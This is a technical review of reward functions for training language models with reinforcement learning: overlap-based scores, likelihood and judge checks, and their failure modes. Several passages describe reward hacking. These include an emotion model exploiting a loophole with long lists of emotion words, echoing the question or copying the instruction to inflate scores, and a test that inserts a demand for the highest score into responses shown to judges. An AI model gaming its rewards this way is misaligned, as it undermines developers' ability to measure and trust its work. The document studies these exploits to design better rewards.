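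### Emotion labels and the three length penalties

Merging synonyms would have helped with some of these mismatches, but it also creates a loophole, which the emotion model exploited. To score an answer, *AffectGPT-RL* first maps word forms to a base word, so that "happier" becomes "happy". It then merges synonyms such as "joyful" and "happy". Finally, it groups related emotions using an emotion wheel, a diagram that places specific emotions around broader ones. After removing duplicates, it computes F1 between the predicted groups and the annotators' groups, and averages the score over five wheels.

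Suppose the annotators' labels fall into two groups, happiness and surprise. The answer "happy" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. "Happy, joyful, cheerful, delighted" scores the same if all four words belong to one group, because the program counts the group only once. If any of the extra words fall into another group on one of the wheels, they might match a label there.

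Guessing a different emotion is riskier. Adding a second group to "happy" raises F1 to 1.0 if the guess is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong, so the guess raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The trained model wrote long lists of emotion words, which took longer to generate and were harder to read.

To fix this, the team multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the number of predicted words, n, exceeded the number of reference words, m. They tried three formulas for the penalty. The table shows the multiplier each one gives when the reference has three words.

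| Predicted words | 1/(n − m + 1) | m/n | log m / log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The paper ranks the formulas in this order, from strictest to most lenient. This ranking holds for references of three or more words, but not for one-word references. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, the formula ranked most lenient removes the whole reward as soon as the model adds a second word, while the other two halve it.

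The next table shows the effect on a test set of 532 clips, scored with the same emotion-wheel measure on a scale of 100. For the penalties, the team also trained three times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

| Penalty | One run | Three runs | Overlong lists? | Reward degradation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | not reported | yes | no |
| 1/(n − m + 1) | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 | no | yes |
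| m/n | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 | no | no |
| log m / log n | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 | no | no |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, but they lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points in the single runs. That loss is small next to the improvement from 62.52 before reinforcement learning. The true loss may be smaller still, because some of the unpenalised model's lead could come from the extra guesses the penalties were meant to discourage. The team prefers m/n and the logarithm, since the strictest formula also degraded the reward during training. The repeated runs give no reason to choose between those two. The paper reports length only as overlong or not, so it's unclear how many words each penalty removed.

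A penalty of this kind corrects the incentive to write long lists on the training task, but the model can still write them on other tasks. The version that scored 68.05, which matches the score for the logarithmic penalty, did slightly worse than the original model on four tests of sentiment analysis, the task of telling positive feelings from negative ones. Its score on one of them, MOSI, was 79.39, down from 81.30. The team attributes part of the decline to the model adding more specific emotion words where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

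## Overlap with the question alone: FLIP's baseline and TabROUGE

Measuring a text's overlap with the question needs no reference text, because every training example already includes a question. CESAR's question term measures this overlap for reasoning traces. Two 2026 studies tested it in other settings. One concluded that it is unsuitable as a reward for written responses, while the other recommended it for scoring tables.

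### Guessing the instruction from the response

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) wanted to score responses with language models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Such models are poor judges, but the team suspected they are better at writing text than grading it. Their method, FLIP, therefore has the small model write an instruction instead of grading the response.

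1. The policy writes a response to an instruction.
2. The small model reads the response, but not the instruction, and guesses what the instruction was.
3. A program lower-cases the guess and the real instruction, then removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. The reward is the word-level F1 between the two.

For example, one instruction asks for the root meaning of politics, with an emoji at the end of every sentence. From a response that did this, the small model guessed an instruction to explain the meaning and development of the term and include an emoji. The guess has 14 words after preparation, the real instruction has 13, and they share five, so F1 is 10/27, or 0.37. Another response had only one emoji, at the very end. The guess from that response didn't mention emojis and scored 0.17.

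The ranking is right, but the emojis are only part of the reason. The first guess would still have scored 0.30 with another word in place of "emoji".

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench2, where a scorer has to pick the best of four responses. Averaged over 13 small models, FLIP was right 34.5% of the time. The same models used as judges were right 17.3% to 21.0% of the time, depending on whether they rated responses singly, compared them in pairs or saw all four together. The judges did worse than random guessing, which would get 25%, partly because the team counted ties and unreadable verdicts as errors. The next table leaves out those ties and unreadable verdicts.

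| Part of RewardBench2 | FLIP (%) | Rating singly (%) | Comparing pairs (%) | Seeing all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 61.3 | 26.6 | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Factuality | 30.7 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 29.5 |
| Precise instructions | 29.0 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 29.5 |
| Mathematics | 39.8 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

FLIP has a large lead only on Focus, which makes sense because a response about the wrong subject leads to a guess about the wrong subject. A response with an arithmetic mistake usually still shows what the problem was. Some factual errors change the guess. For example, when a response gives the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, the small model guesses a question about China. But FLIP mostly measures whether a response is on topic, and much less whether it is correct. A trained reward model with only 0.6 billion parameters got 71.6% on the mathematics questions,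 although under slightly more lenient scoring.

Word-level F1 was also the best of nine ways to compare the two instructions. With four Qwen3 models as guessers, its average accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 36.1% for BERTScore and 31.8% when a 32-billion-parameter model judged the similarity. The team attributes this to instructions being short and often depending on exact names. A similarity model scores "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as close in meaning, even though replacing one with the other changes the instruction.

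### The control that skips the guess

Wang and colleagues checked whether the guess was necessary by computing word-level F1 directly between the instruction and the response. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 responses to each of 300 instructions from four benchmarks, and a scorer picked one response per instruction, a method called best-of-N selection. The table gives a reward score for AlpacaEval and Human Interest, two sets of open-ended requests, and the percentage of correct responses for MATH and for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

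| Benchmark | Scorer | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | FLIP | 2.96 | 3.42 | 3.45 | 3.69 | 3.80 |
| | Direct overlap | 2.96 | 3.51 | 3.23 | 3.39 | 3.15 |
| Human Interest | FLIP | 29.99 | 30.21 | 31.05 | 31.29 | 31.51 |
| | Direct overlap | 29.99 | 29.43 | 28.98 | 27.65 | 24.71 |
| MATH | FLIP | 23.67 | 24.07 | 24.20 | 25.53 | 27.13 |
| | Direct overlap | 23.67 | 23.33 | 21.67 | 23.33 | 22.33 |
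| IFEval | FLIP | 54.00 | 58.10 | 59.70 | 61.20 | 62.50 |
| | Direct overlap | 54.00 | 58.67 | 56.67 | 56.67 | 52.33 |

At N = 1 there is only one response, so the scorers tie. FLIP improves on that score on all four benchmarks. Direct overlap fails most clearly on Human Interest, where its score falls with every response added, from 29.99 to 24.71, so picking a response at random would have been better. On IFEval, it helps at first but ends below its starting point. On MATH, it drops by only four questions out of 300, which could be chance, and on AlpacaEval it still ends slightly above its starting point.

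Wang and colleagues conclude that FLIP works because of the guess, not word overlap alone. They add that direct overlap is unfit for training because a response that repeats the instruction word for word gets a perfect score of 1. CESAR's consistency reward has the same weakness, since copying the question and its options earns the maximum. Wang and colleagues didn't observe this copying because they didn't train a model on direct overlap. But their results show that choosing responses by direct overlap can favor worse ones even when no model has learned to exploit the score.

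Response length may explain part of the failure, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Direct overlap tends to favour short responses, as does the ROUGE-L reward in LambdaPO. FLIP largely avoids this because the two instructions it compares are both short.

In the politics example, by a hand count that ignores the emojis, both responses match the same five words of the instruction: "root", "meaning", "politics" and "of" twice. The better response has 62 words and scores 0.13, and the worse one has 46 and scores 0.17. Direct overlap scores the worse response higher only because it is shorter. A control that compared only responses of similar length would show how much of FLIP's advantage comes from the guess itself.

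FLIP could also reward copying, since a response that restates the instruction makes the instruction easy to guess. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a paraphrase of the instruction into a rejected response, while for the judges they inserted a demand for the highest score. FLIP remained more accurate than the judges. But they didn't test a response containing only the instruction, which would be a more direct attack.

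Their training experiment is more reassuring. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, then checked how often it repeated the prompt when responding to another set of instructions.

| Kind of repetition | Before training (%) | After training with FLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, word for word | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Paraphrase of the prompt | 34.3 | 35.3 |

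Copying fell even though this run had no penalty for drifting from the reference model. The trained model also averaged 64.6% or 64.9% on five benchmarks, depending on which small model did the guessing, up from 62.3% before training. With the same small models used as judges instead, the averages were 63.5% and 64.1%. This is fairly good evidence that FLIP did not teach the policy to copy, at least over 400 training steps. Fan and colleagues could have checked CESAR's traces for copying in the same way.

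### Scoring tables instead of prose

*Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares text directly with the question, but uses a different kind of text. Its score, TabROUGE, is for models that answer a question about a table by changing the table in steps, such as selecting columns, filtering rows or computing a new column. The paper's full method, RE-Tab, uses this score.

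1. The model reads the question and up to 20 rows of the table, then chooses one operation.
2. A program carries out the operation and writes the resulting table as text. Each cell becomes "[header] is [value]", so a row might read "Result is W 55-7, At least 20 is Yes".
3. The program computes the score, r = LCS(Q, T) / |T|. Here Q is the question, T is the table's text, |T| is the length of that text, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the precision half of ROUGE-L.
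4. The program adds the score to the model's prompt, and the model chooses its next operation.
5. The run ends when the model answers or when its last five scores have a variance below 0.005.
6. The model makes several runs, and the program keeps the answer from the run with the highest total score, R = Σ r.

Dividing by the table's length favours small tables that contain the question's words. The paper's example question is how many games a team scored at least 20 points in. The table lists five results, 55–7, 27–50, 6–31, 34–36 and 45–16, so the right answer is four. The next table gives hand-calculated scores for some tables a model could produce, counting each result such as "55-7" as one word.

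| Table | Rows | Longest match | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Column "At least 20" added | 5 | 3 | 45 | 0.07 |
| Only the "Yes" rows kept | 4 | 3 | 36 | 0.08 |
| Only the "No" row kept | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Same row, with the whole question as the column name | 1 | 12 | 18 | 0.67 |

Adding the useful column and keeping the right rows both raise the score, as the team intended. But keeping only the wrong row raises it four times as high, because that table is shorter. The score would also be the same if the model had swapped "Yes" and "No". The match here comes entirely from the header, although Kwok and colleagues say the encoding rewards the link between a header and its values.

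### How much the table score helped

The team tested RE-Tab with six language models on three sets of table questions (WikiTableQuestions, MMQA and MMTU). With two ways of planning the operations, this gave 36 comparisons between a single run with the score and a single run without it. The score raised accuracy in all 36, by 11.5 points on average. Kwok and colleagues report a larger average gain of 26.7 points. That figure probably also includes the benefit of sampling many runs, or uses a different baseline.

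These gains are consistent, which is decent evidence that something in the method helps, but it may not be the overlap. The program also stops the runs early, which could explain the gains, since the team found that models often reached the right table and then spoiled it with further operations.

The stopping rule seems to depend very little on the score. Of the 1,690 final scores in the team's calibration data, 96% were 0.10 or lower. The variance of five scores between 0 and 0.10 is at most 0.003, which always meets the threshold of 0.005. If earlier scores in a run were similar, the rule would end most runs as soon as they had five scores. A control with a fixed limit of five operations would show whether the words of the question mattered.

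A separate ablation is less favourable to TabROUGE. It compared a majority vote over several runs, which does not use the score, with the full method and with a version that used the score only to choose between finished runs.

| Dataset and model | Majority vote (%) | Score chooses the run (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions, Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| WikiTableQuestions, Ministral-3-8B | 44.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
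| MMQA, Qwen3-8B | 35.4 | 31.6 | 32.9 |
| MMQA, Ministral-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| MMQA, GPT-oss-20B | 59.5 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| MMTU, Qwen3-8B | 14.1 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| MMTU, Ministral-3-8B | 18.5 | 20.6 | 22.8 |
| MMTU, GPT-oss-20B | 19.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

Choosing runs by their score did worse than a majority vote in six of the eight conditions. The full method did worse in four, and on average it scored 1.6 points below the majority vote. These results are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which GPT-oss-20B reached 77% on MMTU with the full method. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

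This ablation is the closest counterpart to the direct-overlap control for FLIP, because both use overlap with the question to choose between finished outputs. The two papers' results are more alike than their conclusions, since neither experiment supports overlap as a way to pick the best output. The comparison isn't exact, because a majority vote is harder to beat than a random choice.

The score carries some information about correctness. Runs with a final score of zero were right 22% of the time, compared with 53% for scores between 0.05 and 0.10. But a third of the correct answers in the calibration data had a score of zero.

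Kwok and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with TabROUGE as a GRPO reward. Accuracy rose from 32.65% to 77.55% on WikiTableQuestions and from 25.32% to 58.23% on MMQA. On MMTU, it rose only from 36.96% to 41.30%, below the 52.17% that the untrained model reached with the full method. They attribute this result to a shorter training run, which they had to use because of memory limits. They describe the experiment as preliminary and report no run with a correctness reward or a random one, so the gains can't be credited to overlap alone.

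### Three ways the table score goes wrong

Kwok and colleagues identify three failure modes.

The score can miss useful evidence that is worded differently from the question. In one example, the model correctly computed a column called "margin", selected it and kept the rows with a margin above 20. The score stayed at zero throughout because the new column shared no words with the question. Converting miles to kilometres can lower the score in the same way.

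A model can also create a column that echoes the question. When one question asked for a ratio between two numbers of shares, Qwen3-8B named its new column "ratio", and the score rose from 0.137 to 0.150. The run still failed because the model then reset the table by mistake and gave no answer, not because of the new column.

A misleading column name can make a wrong table look relevant. In one pair of runs, both models created a column called "At least 20", and the run with the wrong answer scored higher (0.113) than the run with the right answer (0.103).

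Echoing the question raises the score the first time a word is copied, contrary to the team's argument that it doesn't help because the extra words lengthen the table as much as they lengthen the match. Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it larger. In the football example, extending the column name from "At least 20" to the whole question adds nine words to both the match and the table, and the score for the one-row table doubles from 3/9 to 12/18. With all four correct rows, it also doubles, from 0.08 to 0.17. Only further copies lower the score, since they lengthen the table without lengthening the match.

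In practice, the models seldom gained from this. In an audit of 102 computed columns, 34 had a name that shared at least one content word with the question, but the team found only one run in which such a column measurably raised the score. Many of these names were probably just sensible, such as "ratio" for a ratio. An important limitation is that the audited models had not trained on TabROUGE, so they had no chance to learn that echoing the question raises the score. Kwok and colleagues don't report how the model they trained with GRPO named its columns.

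They also ran a stress test, in which they changed the wording of tables and checked whether the score still ranked the correct table above a wrong one. Renaming columns reversed 0.8% of the rankings that had been right, and paraphrases, unit conversions and derived columns reversed none. But a program had chosen as "correct" the part of the original table that shared the most words with the question, and as "wrong" the part that shared the fewest, so an overlap score would naturally rank the first higher. The test shows that small changes in wording don't erase a large difference in overlap, but it doesn't show whether the tables with more overlap are the useful ones.

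### What the model is free to write

The two settings differ mainly in how much of the scored text the model controls. A policy that writes prose controls every word, so it can freely repeat the instruction. A model that works on a table outputs operations, and a program then produces the text, with headers and values that mostly come from the original table. If no column mentions points, selecting columns can't put the word "points" into the result.

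Overlap is also more informative under this constraint. A question about a table often names the columns that contain the answer, so a match can show that the model kept the right ones. A good written response, by contrast, mostly adds words that the question doesn't contain.

The echoed column is possible because the model can name the columns it computes. A developer could prevent this by leaving invented names out of the scored text, but that would also remove the credit for helpful names such as "At least 20". The score would then reflect even less of the evidence that a model derives for itself.

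The model chooses every word in a free-form reasoning trace, as it would in a column name. TabROUGE's results therefore give little support to CESAR's question term, which scores such traces. The direct-overlap control for FLIP is a closer comparison, though it tested complete responses to instructions rather than short traces about audio.

One possible constraint is to score only the parts of a trace that the model can't make up. For example, an audio model might call a separate program that labels the sounds in a recording, then select the segments it needs. The reward would compare the question with the labels of those segments and ignore the model's commentary. Copying the question into the trace would then earn no reward, although any mistakes in the labels would affect the reward.

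FLIP suggests a different constraint, hiding the question from the scorer. *BOW* (2025), a method for training models to reason about which words could come next, gives a formal reason for this. If a scorer is given the context as well as the reasoning, it may rely on the context alone, so the reward no longer depends on the reasoning. A small model could read one of CESAR's traces and guess the question. CESAR's description of sharp, rhythmic vocal bursts might well lead it to guess a question about laughter, even though the description earned little credit for overlap. But a trace that lists all the options would also make the question easy to guess, and Wang and colleagues designed FLIP for longer, open-ended responses, not for multiple-choice questions.

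Neither constraint makes the score a test of valid reasoning. In the football example, the model could reach the 0.33 for the wrong row just by filtering for "No" instead of "Yes", without inventing more names or copying more of the question.

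## Checks that use a model: likelihood, shuffled options and judges

Unlike a word count, a language model can respond to the meaning of a trace, so it can distinguish "Yes" from "No", and an option that the trace supports from one that it rules out. Three teams used language models in this way to reward agreement between trace and answer. They also measured how often the two agree, which Fan and colleagues did not do for CESAR.

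*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to watch a video of someone doing an everyday task and choose the next action. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used questions about videos and images, and its method is called ACRE. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used law and medical exams. The results below come from Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of outputs whose answer agreed with the trace, according to a separate language model.

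| Study and test | Before reinforcement learning | After standard GRPO | After training with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, next action in a video | not reported | 57.9 | 82.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, MathVista (mathematics with images) | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU (video questions) | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Lin and colleagues, law | 92.3 | 69.3 | 94.1 |
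| Lin and colleagues, medicine | 88.7 | 81.3 | 89.5 |

Standard GRPO lowered the rate in all four cases with a starting figure. The checks mostly reversed this drop, leaving the rate only slightly above where it began. The rates aren't comparable between studies because each team used a different judge. The judges are also imperfect. The one used by Lin and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.61 with a human reader.

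Under standard GRPO, 285 of 2,114 answers to the law questions (13%) were right but disagreed with the trace, a mismatch that an answer check rewards. CLARITY cut the number to 42. The problem was rarer in Video-R1-7B, a video model that other researchers had trained with GRPO. Huang and colleagues found that 2.5% of its outputs on MMVU had flawed reasoning and a right answer, while 18.4% had sound reasoning and a wrong answer. The second mismatch is also harmful, because GRPO then makes the sound reasoning less likely.

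### How likely the trace makes the answer

GRPO-CARE uses a second copy of the model as its checker.

1. The policy writes a group of traces and answers to the same question.
2. A program sets aside the outputs with wrong answers.
3. The second copy reads the question, the video and each remaining trace. The program records the average probability that this copy gives to the tokens of the answer, and counts anything above 0.95 as 0.95.
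4. An output earns a bonus of 0.5 on top of the 1 for a right answer, unless its probability is more than 0.01 below the average for the remaining outputs.
5. Every ten training steps, the second copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current policy.

Suppose four outputs have right answers, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.85 and 0.40. The cap lowers the first two to 0.95, so the average is 0.79. The first three outputs earn the bonus but the fourth doesn't, perhaps because its trace supported another option.

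A likelihood check doesn't require the trace and the answer to share any words. A trace that counts "three rings" should make the answer "3" likely, even though CESAR's answer term gave that pair a score of zero.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers at three levels of difficulty and the consistency rate.

| Training | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens | New tasks and places | Consistency |
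|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| No penalty for drifting from the reference model | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| No penalty, bonus proportional to the probability | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| No penalty, bonus if the second copy answers correctly from the trace | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

About half of the 24.5-point gain in consistency came from removing the drift penalty rather than from checking the trace. The team attributes this to the penalty mostly constraining the trace, which is much longer than the answer. The bonus added 12.4 points of consistency and 2.1 points of accuracy at the hardest level, or about 28 of 1,321 questions.

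The version in which the second copy wrote its own answer had the highest consistency rate, but it was less accurate at every level than the version with no check. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of sampling those answers.

GRPO-CARE also reports that the all-or-nothing bonus worked better than the proportional one, and suggests that it relies less on imperfect probabilities. But the all-or-nothing bonus can still exaggerate small differences. In a group of eight right answers where seven traces have a probability of 0.90 and one has 0.88, only the output with 0.88 misses the bonus. Because GRPO-CARE divides by the standard deviation, that output gets an advantage of −2.65.

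A more basic weakness is that the second copy sees the question and video as well as the trace. If it can recognise the right action without the trace, it may give the answer a high probability after almost any trace that doesn't contradict that answer. A trace that only states the answer should also score well.

Chen and colleagues don't report training time. The extra computation is probably modest compared with standard GRPO, which already runs a reference copy of the model over each output to calculate the drift penalty.

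### Reordering the options

ACRE checks whether the model being trained still chooses the same answer after a program shuffles the options. The model first writes a reasoning trace and an answer. It then receives the shuffled question with its original trace and answers again without further reasoning. The next table shows the total reward, counting 1 for a correct first answer and leaving out the rewards for format and length.

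| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 |

A right answer loses only 0.1 points if its trace doesn't lead to the right option after the options are shuffled. That is half the separate bonus for right answers with 320 to 512 tokens. The check makes a larger difference when the first answer is wrong, because a trace that leads to the right option after the shuffle gets 0.9 instead of 0.3 or nothing. This rewards some of the sound reasoning that standard GRPO would discourage.

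The small penalty can still matter in a group where every first answer is right, since ACRE also divides by the standard deviation. Accuracy on MMVU fell from 65.6% to 64.5% when Huang and colleagues removed the penalty, and to 63.7% when they doubled it. These are single runs, so the best size for the penalty is uncertain.

The team reports two consistency rates. One is the judge's rate, shown in the table at the start of this section, and the other is the percentage of questions on which the model chose the same option after the shuffle. Human experts checked 50 outputs from each test and found a pattern similar to the judge's. On MathVista, 41 were consistent after standard GRPO and 45 after ACRE. On MMVU, the numbers were 41 and 43.

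| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After standard GRPO | After ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 5.9 | 10.4 | 17.3 |
| MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| VideoMME | 12.5 | 25.6 | 29.6 |

The lowest of these rates are surprising, because a model that guessed at random both times among four options would choose the same one about 25% of the time. Huang and colleagues explain that many traces end with a letter, as in "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C stands for a different option, and a model that follows the letter changes its answer.

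In that case, the answer depends on a part of the trace that is no longer true. A low shuffle rate is therefore poor evidence that the trace and answer are unrelated. ACRE could also raise the rate by teaching the model to write out the option instead of its letter, which would be useful but wouldn't improve the reasoning. Counting the traces that end with a letter before and after training would show how much of the gain came from this.

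ACRE can also make the opposite error, because a model that recognises the answer from the video alone would choose the same option twice and earn the full reward, whatever its trace contained. ACRE changes the options but keeps the trace fixed, so it can't show that the trace produced the answer.

ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% with standard GRPO to 63.7% on three sets of video questions, and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two sets of mathematics questions. In a smaller run, training took 24% longer, at 5.6 processor-hours instead of 4.5. The second pass adds little time because it produces only an answer. The method needs options to shuffle, so it works only for multiple-choice questions.

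### Asking a second model what the trace concludes

CLARITY hides the answer from its checker, much as FLIP hides the instruction. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reads the exam question and the trace, then lists the options that the trace supports. A program compares this list with the policy's answer. The policy loses a point if they differ or if the checker can't find a clear conclusion.

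The checker only has to interpret statements such as "option B is invalid", which is easier than grading the reasoning because it requires no knowledge of law or medicine. The next table shows how much the checker helped, averaged over the two exams.

| Training | Consistent (%) | Right (%) | Right and consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 39.4 | 35.5 |
| Standard GRPO | 75.3 | 61.1 | 51.4 |
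| Same small model grades the reasoning | 82.3 | 57.8 | 51.1 |
| Reworked questions, no check | 82.2 | 61.1 | 55.1 |
| Consistency check, original questions | 91.6 | 59.3 | 56.0 |
| CLARITY (check and reworked questions) | 91.8 | 61.3 | 58.9 |

Consistency was much better when the same small model had the narrower task. On the original questions, the check raised consistency by 16.3 points but lowered accuracy by 1.8. CLARITY recovered that loss by also turning easy questions into harder ones that combine statements from several questions. The harder questions alone raised consistency by 6.9 points, so the check accounts for only part of the improvement.

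The policy can exploit this kind of check by writing less. A trace that contains only "B is correct" is always consistent with the answer B. Lin and colleagues therefore began with a short stage that rewarded the policy for discussing the options one at a time. Without this stage, the traces became much shorter and more superficial.

Larger checkers also caught more inconsistencies. The 7-billion-parameter model caught 94% of those that a much larger model found, the 1.5-billion-parameter model caught 40% and the 0.5-billion-parameter model caught 21%. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter model led to simpler traces that the checker could easily read.

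The team also tried replacing the checker with a program that searched for fixed text patterns. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a simple rule with a model for the same job. Accuracy fell by 11.4%, and the policy wrote shorter traces focused on matching the patterns. Word overlap doesn't require a fixed format, so it might not fail in the same way, but the result shows that a policy can readily adapt to a simple rule.

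CLARITY's main cost is time. Training took about 8 hours without the checker and at least a day with it.

*Audio-Thinker* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge for questions about audio, the same field as CESAR. Qwen3-8B-Base takes the reasoning trace and the answer and outputs 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The policy gets this reward only when its answer is correct, so it gains nothing from reasoning that matches a wrong answer.

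The team observed that this reward alone could produce traces that agreed with the answer but relied on bad logic or false information. It therefore added a "think reward", in which the same judge scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1. Because the judge reads only text, it can detect that a conclusion doesn't follow from the sounds a trace describes, but it can't check whether those sounds are in the recording.

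The policy can also avoid the consistency check. Audio-Thinker lets the model answer without reasoning and gives such answers full marks for consistency. This makes sense on easy questions, where the aim is to save effort, but it means the consistency reward can rise without the traces improving.

Audio-Thinker and CESAR both trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions from AVQA, so their scores on MMAR can be compared. Audio-Thinker scored 65.3% and CESAR 62.7%. The judge's consistency reward probably had little to do with this lead, because adding it raised Audio-Thinker's score only from 64.2% to 64.4%, or two questions in 1,000. The reward that teaches the model when to reason made a larger difference, raising the score to 64.2% from the 61.8% reached with ordinary GRPO and a trace for every question.

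The consistency reward raised Audio-Thinker's score on MMAU Test-mini from 71.5% to 72.5%. Wu and colleagues used an older version of that test, so these scores may not be comparable with CESAR's. The researchers report accuracy for each version of the model but no consistency rate.

### Comparing meanings with sentence embeddings

Sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that SIMILE used to compare translations, take less computation than a judge and can match synonyms that word overlap misses. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) used them to compare a model's trace with a stored one on questions about medical images.

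A small model turns each step of both traces into an embedding. A program then finds the in-order matching of steps with the smallest total distance, allowing one step to match several. It divides this total by the number of steps in the stored trace to get d, and the reward is exp(−d). The reward is 1 when d is 0, 0.61 when d is 0.5 and 0.37 when d is 1.

Adding this reward to the usual rewards for format and correct answers raised mean accuracy on six datasets from 65.9% to 68.9%. Accuracy improved on all six, which is decent evidence that the stored traces helped. But the reward wasn't compared with one based on word overlap with the same traces, so the result doesn't show that embeddings work better than words.

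Unlike CESAR's formula, this method considers the order of the steps. It also tends to favour traces no longer than the stored one, because extra steps add to the total distance. Its main weakness for checking consistency is that sentences with opposite conclusions can have similar embeddings. For example, "the heart appears normal" and "the heart does not appear normal" could have similar embeddings because they concern the same organ and property.

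The reward also doesn't directly measure whether the trace agrees with the policy's own answer. A developer could instead compare embeddings of the trace's last sentence and the answer, but embeddings are poorly suited to this because they don't clearly distinguish opposite statements.

### What reward models respond to

A judge's score can depend on something other than what the developer wants to measure. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, investigated this with reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. They collected 32 solutions per question, scored them, and scored them again after changing the input in one of these ways:

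- removing the question
- replacing it with a different question
- changing the numbers in it
- removing the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer

The paper plots how much the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model changed. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Replacing the question or altering its numbers changed them more, and removing all the reasoning changed them most.

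The team then used four reward models to pick the best of several solutions. The next table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions, and the Llama models chose from eight solutions written by a weaker policy.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Different question | First half of solution removed |
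|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 |
| Llama 8B, scores steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 |

Removing the question made little difference to the Skywork models. It hurt the Llama models more, and the one that scores whole solutions lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had gained through selection. Substituting a different question hurt all four models more than removing it, and the Llama models then did slightly worse than no selection.

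Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent and complete, not whether it follows from the problem. The small effect of removing the question supports this, but the effect may also be small because a reward model can infer most of the question from a worked solution, which usually repeats the numbers in the problem and makes its aim clear.

The other results are also less damaging than the paper suggests. Changing the numbers in a question probably makes the old solution wrong, so a good judge should change its score. Using a different question has a large effect, which shows that these models use the question when they have it.

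The study is still a good reason to test a judge before relying on it. For a consistency reward, a developer could keep the trace and replace the answer with another option. If the verdict often stays the same, the judge isn't checking agreement. Replacing the question or the recording would show whether a high score depends on it.

### When shared words are a sign of copying

CESAR treats words shared by the trace and the answer as evidence that the two belong together, but Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, treat them as evidence of copying. Their model is given a film clip and plays one of the characters. It describes the scene, reasons about how the character would react, and then produces the character's next line.

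One part of their reward measures whether the description and reasoning help to predict the correct line.

1. A program removes any sentence from the reasoning that copies the model's own answer.
2. A fixed copy of the model reads the clip, the dialogue so far, the description and what remains of the reasoning. The program records the average log-probability that this copy gives to each token of the correct line.
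3. The program repeats the measurement without the description and reasoning, and subtracts the result.
4. It also subtracts a penalty for words copied between the reasoning and the answer.

Suppose the average log-probability is −2.0 without the reasoning and −1.6 with it. The gain is 0.4, and a copying penalty of 0.3 would reduce the reward to 0.1.

This corrects two weaknesses in GRPO-CARE. Subtracting the probability without the reasoning prevents the policy from earning credit for a line the fixed copy could already predict. Removing copied sentences prevents it from earning credit just by writing its answer twice.

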